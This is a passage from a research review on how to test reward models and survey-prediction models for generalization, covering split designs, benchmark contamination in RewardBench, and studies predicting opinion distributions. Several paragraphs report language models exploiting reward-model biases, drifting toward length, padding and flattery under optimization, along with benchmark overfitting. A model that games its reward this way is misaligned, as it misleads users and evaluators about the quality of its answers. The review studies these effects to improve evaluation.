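A model with a low score of this kind should not necessarily ignore length, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answers. It also reports that length and flattery tend to go together, and that a language model trained to exploit one of these biases in a reward model also drifts towards the other. Issues chosen to test one shortcut may therefore test several at once. In other data, there may be little effect of length to test. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, so a rule based on length would help only slightly.

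### What a worst case is good for

Wadoux's team objected that spatial blocks estimate the wrong quantity, and this objection applies more strongly to adversarial splits. Accuracy on the 10 issues where length misleads does not measure the accuracy a ministry would get on questions about the railways, next year's questions or any other set that someone plans to use. The results on the seven language tasks support the objection, because the adversarial scores were too high on some tasks and too low on others.

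The other part of the objection is that a test set built from hard items tends to include mislabeled comparisons and careless answers, because these are hard to predict. Suppose that people's usual preference is the longer statement in 70% of comparisons, but they give their usual answer only 86% of the time, as in some of the contested kidney choices. A random test set would contain 14% reversed answers, while a hard test set made up only of comparisons where someone rejected the longer statement would contain 28%. A model that knew everyone's usual preference would score 86% on the random test set and 72% on the hard one.

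Selecting whole issues reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose people choose the longer statement 63% of the time on every issue, so no issue goes against the shortcut. With only 10 comparisons per issue, the 10 issues where people were recorded choosing the longer statement least often would still average about 42% by chance. A developer can fix this by using half of each issue's comparisons to choose the issues and the other half for the test. The length rule's expected score would then return to 63%, and the developer would see that the chosen issues don't go against the shortcut.

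Repeated human judgments are another safeguard. Godbole and Jia compared each label with the judgments of several other people and found that human accuracy fell by up to 5.1 points on their rare sentence pairs. The accuracy of one of the stronger models fell by 8.4 points on the same split, so more than half of its drop may reflect items that people also found difficult or ambiguous. They contrast their split with adversarial filtering, which deletes items that are easy for a chosen model. Human accuracy fell from 88% to 78% on the hardest set produced that way.

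A hard test can also be unfair if the training data lack what the model needs to pass. If the developer removes every issue on which long statements lose, the remaining data support a preference for length. Reif and Schwartz found that putting 20% of the counterexamples back into training recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even 70% did not recover all of it. A developer could likewise return two of the 10 issues to training and test on the other eight. A large improvement would suggest that collecting a few more issues of this kind is worth the money.

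The reply to this objection is that an adversarial split works as a stress test. Engineers load a bridge beyond normal traffic to find its weak points, and they don't claim that the result describes normal use. Here the developer only needs to know whether the model depends on length, and the difference between 63% and 35% shows that it does. Dhar and colleagues conclude from their review that the choice between random and adversarial evaluation depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

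Stress tests may also help in choosing between models. Napoli and White's validation sets draw on robust optimization, which picks the option with the best worst-case result. These sets led to better model choices for unfamiliar data than other splits did. The rankings in the 19 languages are slight evidence against this benefit, so it probably depends on how unfamiliar the later data are.

The reply is most convincing for reward models, because their use creates difficult cases. When a program picks the best of 16 statements, or a language model trains against the reward model's score, the process favours any text that scores higher than it should. If length raises the score, the statements will become longer, whether or not people prefer longer ones. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They adjusted the final layer of one reward model to depend less on such features, which raised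 its accuracy on the hard comparisons from 20.3% to 56.1%. Language models they trained with the adjusted scores wrote less padding and flattery, at about the same judged quality. The stress test matters less for a survey researcher who only predicts answers to fixed statements, because those statements aren't selected or written to score highly.

The table sets adversarial splits beside the cluster and temporal splits.

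| | Cluster split | Temporal split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it estimates** | Average accuracy on new issues of the same general kind as those in the data | Accuracy on a later period's mix of known and new issues | No average; how far accuracy falls under one chosen kind of difficulty |
| **What it needs** | A way to group questions, and preferably 50 or more groups | The date of every judgment, and later data that resemble the intended use | A distance measure or a suspected shortcut, and repeated judgments to check for noise |
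| **How it fails** | Close relatives in different clusters raise the score; clusters that are too broad can lower it | Returning questions raise the score; changes in how the data were collected can lower it | It selects noise or skills the training data cannot teach, or separates the data on a feature that doesn't matter |

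## Opinion surveys split in different ways

Most comparisons between splits so far come from data on forests, molecules and language tasks. Opinion surveys offer evidence about people's judgments. A long-running survey collects answers from thousands of people on many issues and repeats some questions for decades, so each answer is linked to a person, a question and a year. A researcher can hold out single answers, whole years or whole questions from the same dataset, train the same kind of model each time, and compare the scores.

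A survey respondent accepts or rejects a single proposal, so the model has to predict how popular that proposal is. The full issue effect from the earlier formula therefore matters, whereas in a comparison anything that makes both statements more popular cancels out. As a result, a random split probably inflates survey scores more than comparison scores. But everyone responds to the same short survey question, so a model can't score well by preferring the longer of two answers.

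### Three splits of the General Social Survey

*AI-Augmented Surveys*, first posted in 2023 and since revised, compares three splits. It uses the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 General Social Survey questions between 1972 and 2021. About 68% of the questions ask for opinions, 27% ask about behaviour, such as going to the theatre, and 5% test knowledge, so not all of them are value questions. The researchers reduced every answer to yes or no. "Strongly agree" and "agree" usually became yes, while "disagree" and neutral answers became no.

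The model represents each question, respondent and year as a list of 50 numbers. The language model Alpaca-7B processes each question's wording, and a small added layer compresses its output into the question's list. The lists for respondents and years start out random, and training adjusts them to help predict the answers, so people with similar views end up with similar lists. The rest of the network multiplies numbers from the three lists together, so the effect of one can depend on the others. For example, conservative views might affect answers about vaccine mandates more strongly during a pandemic. The output is the probability that the respondent says yes.

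The researchers tested this model with ten-fold cross-validation in three ways, each time removing about a tenth of the data:

1. **Missing answers.** They removed individual answers at random. Other people's answers to the same question in the same year stayed in training.
2. **Missing years.** They removed everyone's answers to a question in a particular year, but kept its answers from other years.
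3. **Missing questions.** They removed all answers to a question, in every year.

The last column of the table shows how often the predicted share of people saying yes was within 5 percentage points of the actual share.

| What the researchers held out | AUC | Accuracy | Group averages within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.868 | 78.3% | 91.9% |
| Missing years | 0.862 | 77.6% | 73.6% |
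| Missing questions | 0.701 | 64.8% | 17.5% |

The amount of training data was about the same in all three tests, so it can't explain the drop in the last row. An appendix gives lower AUCs for what seems to be the same model, 0.829 for missing years and 0.671 for missing questions, but the gap between those two tests is 0.16 in both sets of results.

Removing a year made little difference to the AUC, which was 0.852 even when the missing year was later than every year in which the question appeared in the training data. But this test is easier than a real forecast. The survey samples new people for each wave, so the model can learn a respondent's list of numbers only from that person's other answers in the same year, which aren't available to someone predicting next year's answers. The test also seems to cover only questions asked in at least two years, and 60% of the questions appear just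 once.

The random split also hid large differences between models. On missing answers, the versions built on the language models Alpaca-7B, GPT-J-6B and RoBERTa-large had similar AUCs of 0.868, 0.866 and 0.860. On missing questions, their AUCs were 0.701, 0.661 and 0.573. A developer who saw only the first set of scores might have chosen RoBERTa-large because it is by far the smallest of the three, but it was barely better than chance on new questions.

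Matrix factorization, an older method that finds patterns in the answers without reading the questions, had an AUC of 0.856 on missing answers. A model can therefore score well on a random split without learning anything from the text of the questions, much as the forest model from Ploton's team scored well when trained only on coordinates.

### How much of the gap is lost popularity

Part of the gap may come from how the AUC is calculated. It pools the answers to all questions, so a model can score well using only the popularity of each position. Suppose 80% of people say yes to half of the questions, and 20% say yes to the other half. A model that predicted these percentages for every respondent would give a randomly chosen "yes" answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" 64% of the time, and an equal one 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be 0.80, although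 it would be 0.5 on any single question.

A model loses most of this knowledge when its training data contain no answers to the question. *AI-Augmented Surveys* includes another experiment that shows roughly how much the knowledge helps. The researchers shuffled the respondents' lists of numbers, so that the model predicted each answer with the right question but the wrong person. The AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720, which is still slightly higher than the 0.701 the model scored on new questions with the right person. A model that used only popularity would probably score above 0.720, because the wrong person's list misleads the model.

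The group averages are more direct evidence, since they measure popularity itself. On missing questions, only 34.3% of the predictions came within 10 points of the actual share. A ministry that used this model to estimate support for re-nationalising the railways would probably be off by more than 10 points. The model does predict popularity to some extent, because its predicted averages had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual ones. Always guessing 50% would come within 10 points only 20% of the time if the actual shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

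But polls are not always accurate to within 5 points. When the researchers matched General Social Survey questions with questions other polling organizations had asked in the same year, the results differed by 11.2 points on average. Some of that difference may come from loose matching. Two questions counted as a match if a yes to one generally implied a yes to the other, and such questions can have quite different levels of support.

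To find out how much of the gap comes from not knowing each question's popularity, a researcher could calculate the AUC separately for each question and average the results, because popularity can't help a model rank the answers to a single question. If this average were nearly as high for missing questions as for missing years, the model could still predict who tends to support a new proposal. It would lack only the overall level of support, which a poll of about 400 people could estimate to within 5 points.

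A model trained on comparisons should lose less on new questions, because part of the popularity effect cancels out. This may help explain why Bakker's team found a gap of only 2 to 5.5 points on new topics, although their reward model also read each person's opinion on the new question.

### Related questions left in training

An AUC of 0.701 may still overestimate performance on a new issue. The researchers chose the missing questions at random, so about 90% of the other questions on the same issue stayed in training. Some of these were almost identical to a missing question. For example, the survey has two versions of its question on same-sex marriage, which differ only in whether couples "have" or "should have" the right to marry. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99. When one version was missing, the other had about a 90% chance of being in the training data.

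The test therefore mixes rewordings with new questions on known issues, and probably includes few new issues. The researchers acknowledge that it covers only questions related to others in the survey, and give attitudes to K-pop as an example of a topic the test can't address.

They also ran two checks for leakage from related questions, but both apply to missing years. One concerns modules, which are groups of questions on a subject such as national security or mental health that the survey usually adds or drops together. The researchers listed the modules in each year's survey and removed a tenth of them. The model's group averages were then within 5 points 72.8% of the time, compared with 73.6% when they removed questions separately.

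The questions in the removed modules almost certainly stayed in training for other years. Removing a module from every year would leave the model with no answers to any of its questions, so the result should have been close to the 17.5% for missing questions, or lower. The check shows that the model can do without related questions from the same year, but it doesn't test the model on a new issue.

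In the other check, the researchers removed the questions whose answers correlate most strongly with answers to the target question. Removing the top 10 or even 50 lowered the AUC only slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on broad patterns of belief rather than a few related questions. A simpler explanation is that the training data still included answers to the target question from other years, which made the related questions largely redundant.

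A comparison with chatbots contains a different kind of leak. On missing questions from 2018, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 70.3% of the time, against 67.2% for the trained model. For each prediction, the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target question. Nobody can identify those ten questions until people have answered the target question, so the ministry couldn't do the same for the railways.

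A better test of new issues would remove a whole module from every year. Some modules are large, such as science with 195 questions and the environment with 85. The developer would have to read the questions first, because a module can cover several issues. The religion module, for example, includes a question about the death penalty for murderers, which belongs with questions about crime.

### Three studies of new questions

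Three studies from 2025 trained language models to predict how a group's answers are distributed over the options, such as how many Democrats choose "very likely" and how many choose "somewhat likely". All three report error as the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

#### New topics and another survey

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset called SubPOP in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. Its training set contains 3,229 questions that the Pew Research Center asked its panel of American adults, with the answers of 22 groups defined by characteristics such as income, religion and party. They tested the trained models on about 500 questions from other surveys of the same panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization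 runs.

Training reduced the error of the language model Llama-2-7B from 0.173 to 0.106 on the other Pew surveys, and from 0.206 to 0.121 on the General Social Survey. Before training, the model was hardly better than spreading the answers evenly over the options, which would give errors of 0.178 and 0.208. Resampling the original respondents gave errors of 0.031 and 0.033, roughly the best a model could do.

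Some of this improvement may not come from learning what people value. For example, the answer options include "refused", and a model could reduce its error on any topic by learning that few people choose it. The study also doesn't test the models on familiar questions, so it measures how well they do on new questions but not how much a random split would have inflated the score.

The results for separate topics vary widely. None of the training surveys was devoted to guns, and training reduced the error on a survey about guns by 24% to 30%, depending on the model. On a survey about trust in science, the reduction was 54% to 67%, and the training data included a survey about scientists. This is the pattern to expect if related questions help. But the training data also included a survey on Americans and their data, and two of the three models improved by only 8% or 9% on questions about privacy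 and surveillance. Each of these tests has only 19 to 44 questions, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect. (The published figures by topic for a fourth, larger model repeat its figures by group, apparently by mistake.)

Suh and colleagues also searched for questions that appeared in both the training data and the other Pew surveys. They used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.87, which finds reworded questions but not every question on the same issue.

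#### New countries and new questions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, separated new people from new questions. They trained on 150 questions in 46 countries from the World Values Survey, which asked the same questions in dozens of countries between 2017 and 2022. They kept 35 questions on religion and ethics for validation and tested on a later part of the questionnaire, which deals mainly with politics. They also held out two groups of countries, one of which was made up of eight African countries. The validation questions came from their own part of the questionnaire, so the researchers used unfamiliar questions to decide when to stop training.

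The other measure is a similarity score, where 1 means that the predicted and actual distributions are identical. In the held-out countries, one version of Llama 3 averaged about 0.89 on familiar questions and 0.78 on new ones. The new questions might have been harder, so the table shows how four models scored on both sets before they were trained on the familiar questions. The scores are averaged across the two groups of held-out countries.

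| Model | Familiar questions, before and after training | New questions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.65 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.78 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.75 → 0.78 |

For three of the models, the two sets of questions were about equally hard before training, and training then helped several times as much on the familiar questions. The training data included answers to those questions from people in 46 other countries, so the models could estimate roughly how popular each answer was. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 improved a lot on both sets. Instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, which is a poor prediction when people disagree, and training probably corrected this for familiar and unfamiliar questions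 alike.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each test prompt with one chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, this lowered the similarity score by about 0.06 on familiar questions in the held-out countries, but by less than 0.03 on new questions. The model had evidently learned some differences between countries, but used them less on the new questions.

Three other models, from the Qwen family, don't fit this pattern. In the published results, the smallest scored 0.78 on familiar questions in the African countries and 0.80 on new ones, although the text says that new questions were harder for all models. For the other group of held-out countries, the Qwen models' predictions on new questions are their best by similarity score but their worst by Wasserstein distance. The columns may therefore be in the wrong order, which makes the exception hard to interpret.

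#### Learning differences between groups

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, reused this split to test a different training method. Their method first fits the model to the distributions in the training data, as the others do, then trains it on how answers shift between groups that differ in one respect, such as urban and rural residents. The idea is that a language model may be unable to estimate how many people like sports cars but can still predict that younger people like them more than middle-aged people do.

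For Llama 3, this reduced the error on new questions from 0.081 with ordinary training to 0.064, which suggests that some differences between groups carry over from one question to the next. The gain was smaller in new countries, where the error fell from 0.073 to 0.064, and Huang and colleagues suggest that shifts learned in one population may not hold in another. They report similar gains for two Qwen models, but the baseline errors for these are identical to the ones Cao's team published for different Qwen models, so the Llama 3 comparison is more reliable.

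### Which of these tests contain new issues

The table compares the designs. The figures are Wasserstein distances for Llama-2-7B in the first two rows and Llama 3 8B in the rest. Errors from different surveys aren't directly comparable, so the change within a row is more informative than the difference between studies.

| Study and test questions | What was new | Error before training | Error after training | New issue? |
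|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues: other Pew surveys | Questions, some topics | 0.173 | 0.106 | Some, such as guns |
| Suh and colleagues: General Social Survey | Questions, survey organization | 0.206 | 0.121 | Probably few |
| Cao and colleagues: familiar questions in Africa | People | 0.116 | 0.073 | No |
| Cao and colleagues: politics in familiar countries | Questions | 0.097 | 0.081 | Yes, but related to training questions |
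| Cao and colleagues: politics in Africa | Questions and people | 0.097 | 0.087 | Yes, but related to training questions |
| Huang and colleagues: familiar questions in Africa | People | 0.116 | 0.064 | No |
| Huang and colleagues: politics in familiar countries | Questions | 0.097 | 0.064 | Yes, but related to training questions |
| Huang and colleagues: politics in Africa | Questions and people | 0.097 | 0.079 | Yes, but related to training questions |

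A new survey doesn't necessarily cover new issues. The General Social Survey and the Pew panel cover many of the same topics, and their questions overlap in Suh and colleagues' map of the embeddings. Holding out a block of questions on one topic, as in the World Values Survey split, is closer to what a ministry with a new issue needs. Even in that split, some training questions are about confidence in parliament and political parties, which are closely related to the held-out questions about political systems.

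In these studies, models generalize better to new people than to new questions. In the SubPOP study, training closed about 43% of the gap between the untrained Llama-2-7B and the best possible score for groups outside the training data, compared with 47% for groups inside it. The InstructGPT researchers also found a small drop for new labelers.

Training reduced error on new questions more in the SubPOP study than in the one by Cao's team. The error fell by about 40% in both SubPOP tests, but by only 16% on politics in familiar countries when Cao's team trained Llama 3. One likely reason is that the SubPOP study used 3,229 training questions and Cao's team used 150. The team's World Values Survey training set has 6,841 combinations of country and question, but the relevant sample for a claim about new questions is the 150 questions. With so few, a model can learn how people answered each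 one without finding many rules that apply to others. The SubPOP study's easier test topics and weaker starting model may also have contributed to its larger reduction.

More data would probably help, although the SubPOP results don't show what kind. Models trained on a random quarter of the data achieved 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that 25 times as much data would reduce the Mistral-7B model's error from 0.096 to 0.07. But a random quarter of the data probably still covers most of the topics, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more topics from the benefit of more questions on the same topics. A developer who wants to predict answers on new issues needs to know how much adding topics helps, and could measure this by training one model on 1,000 questions from 10 topics and another on 1,000 questions from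 50 topics, then testing both on topics that neither model was trained on.

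## Overlap and fresh prompts in reward-model benchmarks

Chatbot developers seldom test reward models on survey questions. Most train them on public preference data and test them on a public benchmark from other sources, using a fixed set of prompts with answers already marked as better or worse. Near-duplicate prompts can end up on both sides of this split, even though it looks blocked by source, because benchmarks and preference datasets often take prompts from the same few collections.

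### How RewardBench prompts got into training data

RewardBench, released in 2024, is the most widely used of these benchmarks. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The items cover everyday chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning (mathematics and programming). For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on 81,973 comparisons from public sources, and the larger one ranked first on RewardBench.

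RewardBench's first author, Nathan Lambert, then found that the training data shared prompts with the benchmark. The script in his online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, flags a training prompt if it shares a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. It doesn't compare answers or preferences. The script flagged 5,402 training prompts and found 673 matches on the RewardBench side: 297 on programming, 233 on mathematics, 65 on safety and 78 on general chat.

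Most of the flagged prompts came from the Magpie Ultra dataset. Its makers gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 an empty conversation, and the model wrote what a user might ask. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model reproduced them. Overlap can also occur when a benchmark and a training set share a source. RewardBench took some of its prompts from an older benchmark, which had taken them from Alpaca, a popular training set.

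Liu and colleagues removed the 4,957 flagged comparisons from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models. The table shows the models' RewardBench scores before and after.

| Category | 8-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |
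| **Average** | **92.5 → 93.1** | **93.8 → 94.3** |

Both averages rose, although each model did worse in one category. When the team also removed the 445 flagged prompts in other parts of the data, the scores were almost the same.

Other preference datasets have the same problem. The script flagged 2,394 prompts in Nectar and 15,349 in Preference 700K. Developers have trained several of the leading RewardBench models on such data.

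### Why the scores did not fall

Many of the matches probably came from stock phrases, such as those that introduce a programming exercise, rather than copied prompts. Removing the 4,957 training prompts reduced the count of matching RewardBench prompts from 673 to 460. The script counts matches separately for each part of the training data, so the removed prompts had matched at most 213 different benchmark prompts, an average of at least 23 training prompts each. That many copies of one prompt would be unlikely. Some matches were real copies, though, including a long request to play "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

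Even when a benchmark prompt appears word for word in the training data, the prompt alone doesn't show which answer is better. For Magpie Ultra, Llama generated the answers, another reward model scored them, and each training comparison pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. RewardBench has different answers and uses a different method to determine which is better. If a training comparison paired a clear program with a confusing one, memorizing it would hardly help a model choose between a correct program and a faulty one for the same exercise in the benchmark.

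Scores can rise a lot when the training data include a benchmark's answers as well as its questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six entire benchmarks to a language model's training data. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

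Removing comparisons also changes the training mix. The 4,957 comparisons were about 6% of the data, and if they were of poor quality, removing them would improve the models whether or not the prompts overlapped. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of them conflicted with the preferences in RewardBench. Further filtering, down to 66,000 comparisons, raised the original scores by about 2.5 points, so changes to the mix could mask a one-point inflation from overlap. A useful control would have been to remove 4,957 unflagged Magpie Ultra comparisons at random and retrain.

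### Twenty points lower on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. They also checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

RewardBench 2 offers another check on the Skywork case, because overlap with the original RewardBench should not help much on new prompts. If overlap had inflated the original RewardBench scores, removing it should have lowered scores more on RewardBench than on RewardBench 2. Instead, the cleaned models scored slightly higher than the originals on RewardBench and slightly lower on RewardBench 2 (71.8 against 73.1 for the smaller model and 75.3 against 75.8 for the larger). The differences are small enough to be chance, but they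 are evidence against any large inflation.

The 20-point drop has at least three possible causes. RewardBench 2 has unseen prompts, harder items, and four answers to choose from instead of two.

The change to four answers can explain at most 14 of the 20 points. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 93% of the time. With three wrong answers, at least one will score higher than the right answer on at most 21% of prompts (3 × 7%), so the model's accuracy must be between 79% and 93%.

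The scores by domain for the smaller of the original Skywork models suggest that harder items explain much of the rest.

| Domain of RewardBench 2 | Items | New human prompts? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 495 | Yes | 96.2 |
| Safety | 450 | No | 93.3 |
| Questions with several right answers | 102 | No | 74.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Yes | 69.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Yes | 62.8 |
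| Following precise instructions | 160 | Yes | 42.5 |

The questions about staying on topic have new prompts and four answers each, but the model scored higher on them than on RewardBench's harder chat items (87.3), which they were designed to improve on. New prompts and more answers evidently aren't enough to lower a score. The model did worst on instructions such as answering without the letter "u", a skill that RewardBench does not test separately. The overall score weights each domain equally, and leaving out only this instruction domain would reduce the gap between the two benchmarks from 19 points to 13.

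Malik and colleagues also see signs that developers have tuned their models to RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' models than for models the team trained itself. Such tuning could inflate scores even if the training data contained no benchmark prompts.

### A clean test of inflation

To measure the inflation from shared prompts, a developer has to vary the overlap while holding the model, the training mix, the difficulty of the items and the number of answers fixed. Random assignment can do this:

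1. Divide the benchmark's prompts into two halves at random.
2. For each prompt in the first half, write new answers, collect new judgments, and add the resulting comparison to the training data.
3. Train one model and test it on the original items from both halves.
4. Swap the halves and repeat with a second model.

The inflation is the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen prompts, averaged over the two models. The halves are equally hard on average, and the same model produces both scores in each run.

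The test needs many prompts to detect a small effect. With 1,865 prompts and an accuracy of about 75%, the difference from a single run has a margin of error of about ±4 points. Swapping the halves narrows that margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect of half a point. The developer could also vary how much of each benchmark item appears in the training data, from the prompt alone to the whole item, or assign entire issues to the halves instead of individual prompts.

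### New styles, wordings and subjects

Two other studies test reward models on unfamiliar material. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes prompts from public benchmarks and uses language models to write four answers to each, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrites the prompt four times so that a different answer fits best each time. For example, one rewritten prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

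The best of 24 reward models chose the more suitable answer in 69.97% of pairs, and the highest accuracy in picking the best of all four answers was 49.27%. The model that led on pairs scored 49.16% on the four-way choice, so changing only the format lowered its accuracy by about 21 points. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice, and this model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

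These results show that reward models often miss a requested style and are sensitive to wording. They are weaker evidence of how well the models predict preferences, because each prompt describes what the user wants and the preferences come from language models rather than people. The study also reports no matching score on familiar styles, so it can't measure score inflation.

Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit one has the usual added layer that outputs a score. An implicit one is a language model whose score for an answer depends on how much more probable training has made that answer:

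score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

β is a fixed constant. The team trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general-chat comparisons, and averaged accuracy over six language models.

| Test material | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same prompts, with answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
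| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models lost about 9 points when only the wording of the answers changed. The implicit models did better on new subjects than on familiar ones, possibly because the mathematics and programming items were easier for them, so a change in score between test sets doesn't measure inflation by itself. When the team trained both kinds of model on mathematics instead, they were about 97% accurate on new mathematics items from the same source but only 51–52% accurate on chat and programming, hardly better than guessing.

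A smaller experiment shows how extreme the dependence on wording can be. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the better answer was always the one that agreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. Training the implicit models had raised the probability of particular words, which can lower the score of other words with the same meaning.

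The table shows what kind of novelty each study tests.

| Test | What is new | Are the values new? |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Most prompts, and some skills | No, it mostly tests skills |
| RMGAP | Requested style, and wording of the prompt | No |
| UltraFeedback models on reworded answers | Wording of the answer | No |
| UltraFeedback models on mathematics and programming | Subject | No |
| Agreeing with statements | Statements, and wording of the answer | No, agreeing is always right |

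### Can open benchmarks still measure generalization?

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, a researcher at NVIDIA, argues that anyone can train on a published benchmark, and that filtering by word sequences doesn't catch paraphrases. Developers who publish their training data can be caught training on a benchmark, while those who publish only the finished model probably won't be. Honest developers may then give up, as sellers of good used cars do in George Akerlof's account of a market where buyers can't recognize the bad ones. Wang proposes secret benchmarks, labels showing which developers publish their data, and a standard test in which each reward model trains the same language model.

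The second generation of Skywork models prompted the argument. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a model with only 8 billion parameters beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks. They selected its 26 million training comparisons from a pool of 40 million, which Wang says they did not release.

Wang looked for overfitting in 154 knowledge questions from one of the benchmarks. The prompts end with an unusual instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't change the correct answer. Four Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points, but an experimental version trained on extra data lost 13.6. This suggests that the experimental model relied on the benchmark's format. But the extra loss is only about 13 questions, and Wang accepts that the test is imperfect and the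 result not definitive. Wang also has a stake in the debate as the lead author of a competing published dataset.

Liu and colleagues agree that a single benchmark is unreliable, so they use many. They found that when RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 share a base model or have very similar training data. The strongest evidence for the team's own models comes from RewardBench 2, which appeared only a month before their report. Their new 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 on it, 12 points above its predecessor, and copied prompts are unlikely to explain such a large gain on a benchmark that new.

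*RMGAP*, from May 2026, provides some newer evidence on the other side. Liu's team trained two reward models of similar size on the same comparisons, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version was 6.5 points ahead on average across the seven older benchmarks, but Zhou and Li found it 2 points behind on the new benchmark (68.0% against 70.0%). The Llama version's earlier lead may have depended partly on familiarity with the older benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that Qwen is better at judging style.

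Others try to keep open benchmarks useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who published 40,476 human comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider RewardBench obsolete for the best models, which score above 95%. They point out that many of RewardBench's correct mathematics answers appear in a box while the wrong ones don't, so a model could score well by preferring boxes. They recommend a harder open benchmark instead. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. This works, but each new base model needs newer benchmarks.

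Even a benchmark with fresh prompts can be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well 113 reward models chose among 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark raised a language model's score on a set of other tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 55.6 raised it to 60.7. Only the lower-scoring reward model was built on the same base model as the language model.

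Wang seems right that published benchmarks alone aren't enough, particularly when the training data are secret. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents its prompts from being copied into the training data, but it could still cover the same issues as that data. Its scores would then overstate how well the model handles a new issue, such as a ministry's question about the railways.

### How much of this concerns value questions

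Very little of RewardBench 2 tests value questions. In the benchmark, 44% of the items test facts, mathematics or precise instructions, 27% test whether an answer stays on topic, and 5% have several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The remaining 24% concern safety. Some of these involve values, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, but a rubric sets the right answer, and Malik and colleagues left out the category of subjective matters. The overlap in the Skywork case also had little to do with values, as 79% of the matched RewardBench prompts were on mathematics or programming.

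These choices suit benchmarks of correctness, but they remove the disagreements that a preference model for value questions has to predict. Wang and colleagues also excluded comparisons on which their annotators strongly disagreed, partly because such tasks might be too subjective. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) comes closer to value questions because it has separate test sets for ethics and fairness.

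High scores for correctness are also weak evidence that a model predicts what people prefer. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models on RewardBench 2 and on a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the scores correlated at 0.89. But three were very poor because the team had deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.46. The other 14 models ranged from 50 to 73 on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the human votes.

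Shared prompts are probably a bigger problem for value questions than they were in the Skywork case. Two pairs of programs for the same exercise may have little in common, but most answers to "Should there be a tax on junk food?" take one of two sides, so a model can memorize the popular side, as in the earlier example with 50 issues. The Skywork scores therefore don't justify tolerating overlap in a test of value questions. Deleting prompts with matching word sequences would still leave most of the related questions.
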